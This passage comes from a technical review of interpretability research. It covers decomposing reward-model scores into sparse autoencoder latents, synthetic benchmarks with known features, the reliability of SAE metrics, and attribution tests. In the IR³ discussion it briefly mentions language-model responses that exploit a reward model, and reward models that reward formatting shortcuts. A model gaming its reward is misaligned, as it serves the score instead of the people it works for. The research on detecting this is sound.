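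r = (b + w_r · b_dec) + Σ f_i (w_r · d_i) + w_r · e

Each latent contributes f_i (w_r · d_i) to the score, and the error contributes w_r · e. For example, a latent with an activation of 4 and w_r · d_i = −0.3 lowers the score by 1.2. The value of w_r · d_i for each latent is the same for every response.

The equation holds for any SAE, however poor, because e is defined as whatever is left over. The total is therefore no evidence that the SAE is good, but how the score divides between the latents and the error is informative.

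Nadaf gives the same sum without the error term, as an approximation, and summarises each latent's contribution to the reward by w_r · d_i. This number depends only on the weights, so it can be misleadingly large for a latent that is active in only one text in a million. The standard deviation of f_i (w_r · d_i) over real responses is a better measure of importance. Nadaf also applies the formula to an SAE trained on any chosen layer, although w_r · d_i is a latent's contribution only at the end of the network.

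### What a researcher can check exactly

The most informative check is the share of the reward's variance that the latents account for:

1 − Var(w_r · e) / Var(r)

The variance of the latents' part alone can give a different result from the formula. An SAE with a penalty on its activations tends to make them all slightly too small. If it captured everything relevant at 90% strength, the latents' part would have 81% of the reward's variance, the error would have 1%, and the other 18% would come from the correlation between the two. The formula gives 99%, which is closer to the truth because multiplying the latents' part by a constant would recover the reward perfectly.

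It makes sense to compute this share on the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt, because an SAE could otherwise look good merely by capturing differences between prompts. The constant cancels, and so does any latent that is equally active in both responses:

r⁺ − r⁻ = Σ (f_i⁺ − f_i⁻)(w_r · d_i) + w_r · (e⁺ − e⁻)

A researcher can also ablate a latent by subtracting f_i d_i from the state and applying the head again. The score must change by exactly −f_i (w_r · d_i). As with component attribution, any discrepancy beyond rounding error means the code is wrong.

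This works only if the error stays in place. Some experiments set the latent to zero and then replace the original state with the SAE's reconstruction, which also deletes the error e. Suppose the latent contributes −1.2 to the score and the error contributes +2.0. Removing the latent alone raises the score by 1.2, but using the edited reconstruction lowers it by 0.8, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the latent raises the score. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of circuits in language models, avoids the problem by adding the error back as a separate term.

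### Reconstructing 95% of the activation and 16% of the reward

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how much of the activations' variance it reconstructs. A high figure doesn't guarantee that the reward survives. Let the final state have two independent entries with variances of 95 and 5, and suppose an SAE reconstructs the first perfectly and ignores the second. It then reconstructs 95% of the variance. How much of the reward it keeps depends on the head:

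| Head weights | Reward variance | Share carried by latents | Share in the error | Pairs the latents alone rank correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 95 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| (1, 1) | 100 | 95% | 5% | 93% |
| (0.1, 1) | 5.95 | 16% | 84% | 63% |

The last column assumes Gaussian activations and uses the accuracy formula from the section on theory.

Under the third head, a response with state (10, 2) has a true score of 3.0, and one with state (12, −1) has a true score of 0.2. The scores computed from the SAE's reconstruction are 1.0 and 1.2, which ranks the wrong response higher. The latents contribute −0.2 to the true gap of 2.8, and the reconstruction error contributes 3.0.

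The SAE's training loss weights squared error equally in every direction, so it gives no extra weight to a low-variance direction that the reward head weights heavily. The problem may be smaller in a real reward model than in this example, because training pushes preferred and rejected responses apart along w_r, which presumably makes that direction vary more than most. This is worth measuring, especially since real SAEs often explain far less than 95% of the variance. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the unexplained share ranged from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22.

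### What a good result would leave open

An SAE can be perfect even if w_r doesn't match any single latent. If the score depended equally on 100 latents with directions at right angles, each would have a cosine of only 0.1 with w_r. A latent for French text might correctly have a cosine of zero. A more basic reason not to expect a match is that the directions d_i specify what each latent adds to the state, so they resemble the activation patterns described in the section on theory, while w_r is a filter that extracts a score.

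A high share of reward variance is not proof of success either. Consider a dictionary with just two latents:

f₁ = max(0, w_r · h), with d₁ = w_r / ‖w_r‖²
f₂ = max(0, −w_r · h), with d₂ = −w_r / ‖w_r‖²

Together, the two features reproduce w_r · h exactly for every response. They account for all of the reward's variance, and ablating either one changes the score by exactly the predicted amount, but they only duplicate the score.

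Less extreme dictionaries have the same problem. Suppose the model has one feature for correct answers, which adds 2 to the score, and another for polite ones, which adds 1. An SAE might instead learn one latent for answers that are both correct and polite, worth 3, and separate latents for answers that are only correct or only polite. Both dictionaries give the right score for every response. A researcher would need activations with a known set of features to find out which dictionary the model uses. The next section covers such activations.

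The reward head can show that an SAE has lost information the score depends on, but it can't show that the SAE's latents are the model's own features.

### Experiments on existing reward models

Researchers first tried something close to this in 2024, on a preference model (another name for a reward model) with about 7 billion parameters. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on six of its layers and selected the 2,000 response pairs with the largest gaps in reward. Ablating every latent on every pair would have been too slow, so they used attribution patching to pick the 300 latents that seemed to matter most, then ablated those one at a time.

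Some of the preferences found through the latents were odd. The model penalised web addresses and repeated text, and it gave higher scores to answers with "Thank you. No problem!" added. In one response, ablating a latent for "I don't know" raised the score from 4.79 to 6.02.

They then wrote pairs of answers that differed in one of these respects and checked whether ablating the relevant latents closed the gap in reward, which it often didn't. For instance, a made-up web address still scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris after they ablated the five strongest latents for web addresses. The rest of the gap could have come from latents outside the shortlist, from the SAE's error, or from other differences between the texts, such as punctuation. They couldn't use the head to distinguish these explanations because none of the six layers was the last one. With an SAE on the final state,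 they could at least have measured how much of each gap was in the error.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (*SteerRM*, 2026) measured the error's effect on the score more directly. They applied public SAEs trained on the base language model Llama 3.1 8B to a Skywork reward model built from it. Replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction changed the score by an average of 0.65 to 1.14 for layers 0 to 9. For comparison, Nadaf found an average gap of 4.5 between right and wrong answers on a later version of the same model. Some of the change may cancel between two responses to the same prompt, but an error of about 1 is large enough to reverse close decisions.

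Over those ten layers, the squared reconstruction error rose about seventyfold, while the change in score stayed within the same narrow range. Activations usually grow with depth, which may explain part of the rise. Still, the size of the error seems to be a poor guide to its effect on the reward.

Beyond layer 9, the reconstructions became much worse and the score changes became erratic. Sun and colleagues suggest that reward training had changed the later layers. However, they report that the reconstruction errors closely matched those in the base model, which points to a weakness in the SAEs. Either way, public SAEs are least reliable near the head, where the exact test applies, so a researcher would need to train an SAE on the reward model's own final states. Nadaf estimates that this takes 8 to 24 hours on one data-centre GPU.

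Sun and colleagues mainly aimed to make reward models less sensitive to Markdown formatting. They wrote 500 pairs of responses with the same words, with and without formatting, and chose the ten latents that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. Setting these latents to zero raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on pairs where the wrong answer had the better formatting and lowered it by 5.1 points on pairs where the right answer did, as one would expect if the models had been using formatting as a shortcut. The edit also replaced the original activations with their reconstruction and left out the reconstruction error, so some of the change in accuracy may not come from the ten latents. Running the reconstruction without zeroing any latents would separate the two effects.

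They conclude that debiasing requires an SAE, because subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because they subtracted the difference at each layer they edited. Each layer's difference already includes what earlier layers passed on, so they probably removed the same difference several times. They also subtracted it from responses with no formatting. Fein and colleagues used a single projection at the end of the network against length bias, which did much less damage.

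Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) came closest to the full decomposition in *IR³*. They first trained a network to imitate a reward model, by comparing a language model's responses before and after reinforcement learning. They then trained an SAE on the network's last hidden layer, calculated f_i (w_r · d_i) for every latent, as above, and flagged latents whose contributions were unusually high on responses known to exploit the reward.

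Their SAE's loss has an extra term for the reward:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (w_r · h − w_r · ĥ)²

This is a sensible way to preserve the score, and it would help with the third head in the table. But it makes the variance check less informative, because the SAE is now trained directly to pass it. With a large enough λ, even the useless two-latent dictionary above would have a low loss.

In April 2026, Nadaf listed the full decomposition on a standard reward model as a high-priority experiment not yet run. Nadaf wanted to know whether a few latents have much larger values of w_r · d_i than the rest, and whether a small number of latents can account for most of the reward's variance on new responses. Nobody appears to have published an answer since.

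### Reward models built from latents

Another approach is to build a reward model that reads an SAE's latents directly. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, call their version SARM. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discarded all the later layers, and attached a reward head to the latents:

r = Σ w_i f_i

SARM involves no reconstruction, so its score has no error term. By construction, the score is exactly the sum of the latents' contributions. This makes SARM easy to inspect, but it doesn't test whether an SAE can recover the features of an existing reward model.

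The larger SARM model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork reward model with more parameters. To check whether the SAE helped, Zhang and colleagues replaced its encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, and the score fell to 68.4. So the pretrained latents were useful, but the model kept most of its score without them. Nearly half of the 5.2-point difference came from one of the six subsets, which contains questions with several equally good answers. The random version scored slightly higher on maths.

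Zhang and colleagues also increased the head's weight on one latent associated with safety. The scores of good responses to safety prompts rose, while other scores hardly changed. The size of each change follows from the formula, since multiplying w_i by a constant c changes the score by (c − 1) w_i f_i. The experiment is informative because it shows that the latent, selected on one benchmark, was active mainly on good responses to safety prompts in another.

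The names of the latents are less certain. GPT-4o wrote them after reading texts that activate each latent. One latent is labeled "Calculations and programming" and another "General advice", but the same sentence about reusable code is an example for both. The latent for derogatory and offensive content is also active on a harmless joke about tourists in a bar.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, used an SAE to build a smaller reward model on top of an unmodified language model. For each dataset, they found the 128 latents that were active more often on preferred responses and the 128 that were active more often on rejected ones. They projected the language model's activations onto those 256 directions and trained a small network to turn the projections into a score. They compared this with other inputs:

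| Input to the reward network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections onto selected SAE directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Activations of the selected latents | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| The full activation vector | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions did almost as well as the selected ones, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the SAE found the features people care about. With enough projections, any set of directions will retain most of the information a small network needs to predict the preference. The activations of the selected latents, which researchers normally interpret, were no better overall than random projections.

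Liu and colleagues argue that the SAE version does better on unfamiliar data because its features are more stable. When they used each reward model to filter training data for a language model, the SAE version led to better results than the full activation vector, by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 points. However, each result on the two safety datasets comes from about 1,000 test pairs and has a standard error of more than a point, so the differences there could easily be noise.

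### Choosing latents by comparing responses

In *SAFER* (2026), Shi, Xie and colleagues looked for latents related to safety inside reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They trained an SAE on the residual stream three quarters of the way through each network. For every latent, they added up its activation on preferred responses (A⁺) and on rejected ones (A⁻), and computed

s_i = (A⁺ − A⁻) / (A⁺ + A⁻ + C)

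where C is a constant that keeps rarely active latents from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top latents were to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 with the highest rating.

They tested these latents by using them to clean the training data. They scored each preference pair by how much more the preferred response activated the safe latents, and how much less it activated the unsafe ones, than the rejected response did. They then removed the lowest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models on the rest. Removing 4% of the pairs raised accuracy on safety questions from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. Removing the same number at random gave 93.0% and 94.3%. Swapping the labels of the highest-scoring pairs made the models worse on safety questions but had little effect on ordinary chat.

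The latents evidently help identify pairs that matter for safety, but how much they help is less clear because Shi and colleagues report both 95.95% and 94.83% for the larger model after removing 8% of the pairs. The difference between these figures is more than half the size of the main improvement.

The experiments also don't show that either reward model uses these latents. The value s_i measures only how a latent's activity differs between preferred and rejected responses, and a latent can track that difference without affecting the score, as response length did in the first section's example. A direct test would ablate the 32 latents, keep the SAE's error, and measure how much the reward gap changes on safety questions.

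A latent chosen this way may also respond to something much simpler than its name suggests. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions that a language model had written during reinforcement learning. They trained an SAE on activations from these solutions and kept the latents that best separated the two groups. The selected latents reached a silhouette score of 0.79, where 0 means that the groups overlap completely and 1 means that they are fully separate, so they could easily be taken for features of good reasoning.

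The full set of latents scored only 0.005, so the separation came from selecting the latents. Nagilla and colleagues chose the latents and measured the separation on the same examples, much as selecting only fooled pairs guarantees a positive cosine with w_r. A public SAE not trained on these solutions reached only 0.02, even with its 50 most different latents.

Classifiers could also separate the high-reward solutions from the others using the text alone. One that counts words and phrases had an AUROC of 0.75 on held-out solutions. Another used only the solution's length, whether its reasoning section had an end marker, and whether it boxed a final answer, and reached 0.70. About 99% of the high-reward solutions had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the others. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the latents mostly reflected whether a solution was complete.

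That may be too specific. The word-based classifier did almost as well without the words and symbols that mark a final answer (0.83, compared with 0.84 on the full text in cross-validation), so other differences in wording were enough to separate the groups. The result for the three structural cues also varied widely between subsets of the data. But the problem for interpreting latents is the same whether the cue is completeness or vocabulary, because both can predict the reward without any sign of better reasoning.

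The rewards here only sorted the solutions into groups, so there was no reward head to compare the latents with. In a reward model that scores maths solutions, the head would show exactly how much a latent on the final state adds to the score, but not whether the latent responds to sound reasoning or to the box around the answer. A researcher could write correct and incorrect solutions with and without the box, then measure how correctness and the box each affect the latent's contribution.

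## Synthetic activations with a known set of features

To test whether an SAE has learned the right dictionary, which a reward head can't show, researchers generate artificial activations from features they have chosen, then check whether the SAE finds those features.

### How the data are made

The researcher first picks N directions d_1 to d_N, each of length 1, in a space with D dimensions. Each direction is a feature, though it has no meaning in words. For each activation, the researcher chooses at random which features are active, gives every active feature a strength c_i, and adds them up:

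a = c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + … + c_N d_N

Inactive features have a strength of zero. The SAE trains on millions of these sums without access to the directions or strengths.

The task would be easy if all the directions were at right angles. But networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, and then some directions must overlap. Different combinations of features can also produce the same activation. For example, suppose the features in two dimensions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) could be the third feature with strength 5, or the first with strength 3 plus the second with strength 4. If features are rarely active, one feature is a more likely explanation than two. SAEs depend on this sparsity.

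Features may also be correlated, meaning they are active together more or less often than expected by chance. In the extreme case of hierarchy, a child feature such as "dog" is active only when its parent, "animal", is also active.

Hierarchy is a problem for SAEs because the wrong dictionary can have a lower sparsity penalty than the right one. Suppose the directions d_animal and d_dog are at right angles and a text about a dog activates both with strength 1. An SAE with the true directions uses two latents, whose activations sum to 2. An SAE with a merged latent along d_animal + d_dog uses only that one, with an activation of 1.41. A penalty on the sum of activations therefore favours the merged latent. The "animal" latent then does not activate on dogs, a fault known as feature absorption.

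### How researchers score recovery

The mean matched cosine measures whether an SAE has found the right directions. Researchers compute the cosine between every latent's decoder direction and every true feature, find the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine, and average the cosines of the matched pairs. They call this the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, although it averages cosines.

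F1 measures whether a latent is active at the right times. Precision is the share of a latent's activations that occur when its matched feature is active, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The two scores detect different faults. In the example above, suppose 40% of texts about animals are about dogs. The merged latent, when matched with "dog", has a cosine of only 0.71 with the true direction but a perfect F1. The "animal" latent has a perfect cosine, but it misses every text about dogs, so its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.75.

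Researchers compare the true directions with the SAE's decoder because both are activation patterns. The encoder is a filter, which F1 tests.

### SynthSAEBench

Researchers have long tested SAEs on small artificial datasets, often with fewer than ten features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, February 2026) provides a standard dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active at once. The most common feature is active 40% of the time and the rarest 0.05%. The dataset groups 10,880 of the features into 128 trees, in which siblings are never active together.

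To make correlated features, the generator draws one number per feature from a Gaussian distribution with the desired correlations. A feature is active if its number exceeds a threshold, which is higher for rarer features. The generator then switches off every child feature whose parent feature is inactive.

The amount of superposition depends on how close each direction is to its nearest neighbour. For random directions, the cosine between nearest neighbours is roughly √(2 ln N / D), or about 0.15 here. (The paper prints the formula without the 2, which doesn't fit its own figure.) Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a language model with 2 billion parameters.

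They trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents. The types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents:

| SAE type | How it limits the active latents |
|---|---|
| Standard | Penalises the sum of the activations |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so the number per input varies |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each latent |
| Matryoshka | Works like BatchTopK, but the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents must each also reconstruct the input alone |
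| Matching Pursuit | Picks latents one at a time |

Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best by both scores, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed them best but recovered the features poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU came between them and performed about equally. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let more latents be active, recall rose and precision fell.

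All of these patterns match earlier findings on language models, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as evidence that results on the benchmark carry over to real SAEs. The match shows that superposition, correlation and hierarchy are enough to produce the patterns, but the same patterns could have other causes in a language model.

SAE latents also classify worse than ordinary probes on the benchmark, which is a common complaint about SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fitted a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes had a mean F1 of 0.974, compared with 0.88 for the best SAE, so a linear method could recover nearly all the information.

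The comparison favours the probes in two ways. They were trained on labels marking when each feature is active, and the researchers tuned each probe's threshold to maximise its F1, whereas an SAE latent counted as active whenever it was above zero. Tuning the latents' thresholds in the same way would show how much of the gap comes from the SAE's directions and how much from the zero threshold.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAE designs and training are the bottleneck, since the features here really are fixed directions. But the SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as there are features. Minimising reconstruction error therefore favours latents that mix several features, so even perfect training might not give perfect recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and consider the setup realistic, because SAEs on language models are probably also too small.

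### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs well without the true features

A Matching Pursuit SAE picks the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. An ordinary SAE computes all its latents in one step, so it can't select a latent based on what remains after subtracting the others.

To test how overlap between features affects recovery, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the number of features the same and reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which increases the overlap. As overlap increased, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed more of the variance, but their mean matched cosine and F1 fell. The other SAEs reconstructed less of the variance.

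Geometry explains how this can happen. In 1,536 dimensions, the closest of 4,096 random directions to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, so subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes less than 1% of its squared length. In 256 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.22 and the subtraction removes about 5%. The direction doesn't have to be a true feature in either case. The SAEs in this experiment could take 25 such steps per activation, so in a low-dimensional space they could reconstruct much of an activation with the wrong dictionary.

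### A simpler test that most SAEs fail

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used independent features with no hierarchy, but packed them much more tightly, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features were active at once. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which matched the true number of features and the average number active.

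In one version of the test, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 feature directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE, which keeps exactly 20 latents for every input, recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its stricter limit left less room for other solutions.

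In the other version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

The percentages for this second version overstate the failure. If the recovered features were exactly the most common ones, 7% to 9% of the features would account for 50% to 59% of all feature activity, and the 43% that TopK recovered would account for about 99%. An SAE that misses most features may still represent much of what is active in a typical input, but someone searching for a rare feature, such as one for a dangerous topic, would probably not find it.

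Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four SAE types on SynthSAEBench data. TopK again recovered the features best, and Matryoshka came last, although it came first in the SynthSAEBench paper. That paper did not test plain TopK, and the two studies used different settings and recovery scores. Neither ranking is therefore a safe guide to which SAE to use on a real model.

### Whether the task is solvable

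The data contain no noise, so the right features with the right strengths would explain 100% of the variance. The SAEs explained 67%, which might seem decent on a language model. They may have failed because they were badly designed or because the task was close to impossible.

Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, provides a rough check. If k of N features are active, efficient methods need at least about k × ln(N/k) dimensions, and usually more by a constant factor. In this test, 20 × ln(3200/20) is about 100, the same as the number of dimensions.

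Even in this setting, each activation has only one correct decomposition into 20 features. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) states the condition for this, that no combination of up to 2k features adds up to zero. Random directions meet it here because any 40 of them in 100 dimensions are linearly independent. But there are more than 10^51 ways to choose 20 features from 3,200, far too many to find the right set by trying them all.

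The task is even harder for an SAE's one-step encoder, because when it projects an activation onto one feature's direction, the other active features add random interference of about √(k/D) times the strength of a single feature. The table compares this interference in three tests, the last from *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026).

| Test | Features | Dimensions | Active at once | k × ln(N/k) | Interference |
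|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 210 | 0.21 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 102 | 0.45 |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 8 | 28 | 0.35 |

With interference of 0.45, the projection is about 1 ± 0.45 for an active feature of strength 1 and about 0 ± 0.45 for an inactive one. Since 3,180 features are inactive, around 40 of them will have projections above 1 by chance. If an encoder used every true direction and picked the 20 largest projections, only about 7 would be right. Other linear encoders could hardly do better, because the features are spread evenly in all directions.

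An ordinary SAE therefore can't reliably identify which features are active in this test, even with the correct dictionary. Finding the directions is a different problem, because training can average over a huge number of activations. TopK's 99.9% shows that the directions could be found when all features were equally common. The other three types therefore failed at a solvable task, but the conditions were so close to the limit that we can infer little about SAEs on language models from the size of their failure.

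Nobody knows where real models fall on this scale. The activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, have 2,304 entries. If the model had a million features, the count would be about 920 if 100 were active at once and about 2,430 if 300 were.

Plascencia's test should be comfortably solvable by this count, but standard SAEs failed it too. None of 200 training runs recovered all 256 features with cosines of at least 0.95, and no setting averaged more than 3.6% of them, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect. Doubling the training time for one setting made almost no difference, and none of another 3,300 runs with the usual small-batch training recovered all the features.

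However, these SAEs were not very sparse, typically with a quarter to a half of their latents active, 10 to 28 times the true proportion. In 64 dimensions, 60 or more active latents can reconstruct almost anything, so near-perfect reconstruction is not evidence that an SAE has learned the right features. The sparsity penalty was also small, at most 0.01 for features with strengths between 1 and 2, and it is unclear whether a stronger one would have helped.

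### Which standard metrics track recovery

SAEBench, the most common collection of metrics for SAEs on language models, includes several tests that depend on small classifiers. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) checked three of these tests on SynthSAEBench, where the true recovery is known.

Sparse probing selects the few latents most informative about a concept and trains a classifier on them. Spurious correlation removal starts with a biased classifier, such as one trained only on male doctors and women in another profession. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias goes away. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents that matter most for recognising one class and checks whether classifiers for related classes still work.

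Chanin built artificial versions of these tasks, such as detecting whether feature 1,347 is active, and ran them on 35 SAEs of five types. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the mean matched cosine. A useful metric should have a clearly positive correlation.

| Metric | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 latents used) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
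| Spurious correlation removal (10, 100 or 500 removed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10, 100 or 500 removed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Only sparse probing was positive throughout. It also correctly gave little or no credit for features too rare for the SAEs to represent. Its main weakness was that its scores clustered near the maximum. With 16 latents, accuracy was above 99% for almost every SAE, although their mean matched cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

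Spurious correlation removal looks acceptable at its usual setting of 10 latents, but an artificial SAE that Chanin added, with perfect directions and perfect activations, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, scores on both this metric and targeted probe perturbation fell during training when 500 latents were removed, which would suggest the SAEs were getting worse. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

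The most reliable metric in the study was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of 5, but it still had trouble distinguishing between similar SAEs. The study could not check two other popular metrics against known features because its synthetic features have no meaning. One of these metrics requires a language model to describe latents in words, and the other requires editing facts in a model's output.

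Sparse probing uses only an SAE's encoder, so it does not detect errors in the decoder. In another experiment, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that every latent got another latent's direction. Sparse probing accuracy went from 0.858 to 0.857 and the score for descriptions in words did not change, but the fact-editing score dropped from 0.70 to 0.29. Sparse probing tracks the decoder's accuracy only because training normally improves the encoder and decoder together.

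The evidence from these two benchmarks is also somewhat circular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite agreement with SAEBench as a reason to trust SynthSAEBench, and Chanin uses SynthSAEBench to judge SAEBench. The perfect SAE's low score and the decline during training are stronger evidence than the correlations, because they would indicate a bad metric on almost any data.

### Random baselines on real models

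A researcher can also test a metric on a real model by including SAEs that should do badly. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some of their weights fixed. One version had random decoder directions that never changed. Another could adjust its directions but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A third had a random encoder. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of the network:

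| Metric | Fully trained | Decoder near random start | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues compare the trained SAE with whichever random baseline did best on each metric and conclude that the baselines match it, but no single baseline matched it on every metric. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for editing facts, even with only three training runs per version in each comparison.

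The SAE whose decoder stayed near its random start could still have learned a great deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to that point, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This SAE's success at editing facts therefore doesn't show that random directions are good enough, and the completely random decoder did much worse at that task.

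Sparse probing uses only the encoder, and both versions with a restricted decoder still had a fully trained one, so the random encoder is the fairer baseline for that metric. Its accuracy was 0.64, compared with 0.50 for guessing, which is more than 60% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. With 73,728 latents to choose from, one will often correlate with a given concept by chance. A good sparse probing score therefore means little by itself, and researchers should report how far it exceeds a random encoder's. This fits what Heap and colleagues found when they trained SAEs on random networks.

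### If real activations are not sums of fixed features

All these synthetic tests assume that an activation is a sparse sum of fixed directions. If real networks work differently, an SAE could do well on the tests and still give a misleading picture of a language model.

A network might represent the months of the year as twelve points on a circle. An SAE could cover the circle with four latents or with forty, and neither number would be correct, because the circle isn't made of separate directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention curved features like this as a possible extension but note that they would be hard to score.

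Zhou and Klindt study networks that learn to classify inputs from hidden variables. They prove that the best encoder is generally nonlinear if the correct answer depends on more independent combinations of the variables than the network has dimensions. In their experiments with eight such combinations, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one whenever the network had fewer than eight dimensions, and the difference disappeared at eight.

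This result may not apply to SAEs, though. The proof assumes that the hidden variables can take any combination of values within some region, which rules out features that are exactly zero most of the time. Zhou and Klindt prove that sparse features can be recovered even if they outnumber the network's dimensions, as long as the network has enough dimensions for the combinations that matter.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) tested the assumption on real activations. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of fixed features, then a small SAE with suitable sparsity and a nearly optimal loss should find the most common ones, and larger SAEs should find those and more. They then trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors for search and comparison.

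About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents reappeared in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, the overlap was usually zero and never more than 15%. In some hierarchies, a broad feature became harder to find as the SAE grew and then returned in still larger ones, as the theory predicts.

These results are better than many researchers would have expected. Chanin cites an earlier finding that only about 30% of features recur when someone retrains the same SAE from a different random seed. The two studies used different models and SAEs, so they don't directly conflict. Stable features are also only indirect evidence for the theory. Several SAEs might find the same feature because it reflects a common pattern in the text, whether or not the model computes with it.

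The assumption matters less when a synthetic test isolates a cause that doesn't depend on it. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted to know why many latents never become active in some models. Before training, the input to a latent with encoder weights w is

w · a = w · μ + w · (a − μ)

where μ is the average activation. If μ is large compared with the variation around it, a latent with a strongly negative w · μ can never rise above zero.

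They generated activations with an adjustable offset. The share of latents silenced in this way rose towards 50% as the offset increased, which matches their formula's prediction. Across 454 model-layer combinations, the size of the offset had a rank correlation of 0.82 with that share. In AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, subtracting the average activation reduced the total share of latents inactive before training from 98% to under 5%. The explanation uses only the average and spread of the activations, so it holds whether or not the activations are sums of features.

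## Networks built or trained to run a known algorithm

Synthetic activations have known features, but no network computes anything with them. To test methods that search for a circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a task, researchers need a network whose algorithm they already know.

### Planted causes

The earliest tests of this kind fixed only which part of the input mattered. They checked input attribution methods, which estimate how much each pixel or word contributed to a network's output. Researchers altered the training data so that only one feature could explain the network's success.

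Suppose someone relabels a set of photographs "A" or "B" by coin flip, then prints a small mark on every "A". The original content of a photograph no longer predicts its label, so a network that classifies new photographs prepared in the same way with 95% accuracy must be using the mark. An attribution method should therefore give the mark most of the credit.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modified datasets to create this kind of ground truth. They tested saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an input, attention weights, and rationales, the extracts a model selects as the basis for its answer. They found several deficiencies and recommended testing new methods against ground truth before deploying them. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared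 networks trained to name the object in a picture with networks trained to name the background. The object should get more credit in the first kind of network. Some widely used methods tended to give false positives, crediting features that mattered less.

Training on altered data leaves some doubt about what the network learned. It might recognise the added mark by its colour or by a single corner, and an attribution map that highlights only the corner could then be right. *AttributionLab* (2023) makes the whole test synthetic rather than relying on natural data, but its settings look primitive compared with real ones. All these tests concern the input, and none shows whether a method can find the internal components that carry out the computation.

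### Compiling a program into a transformer

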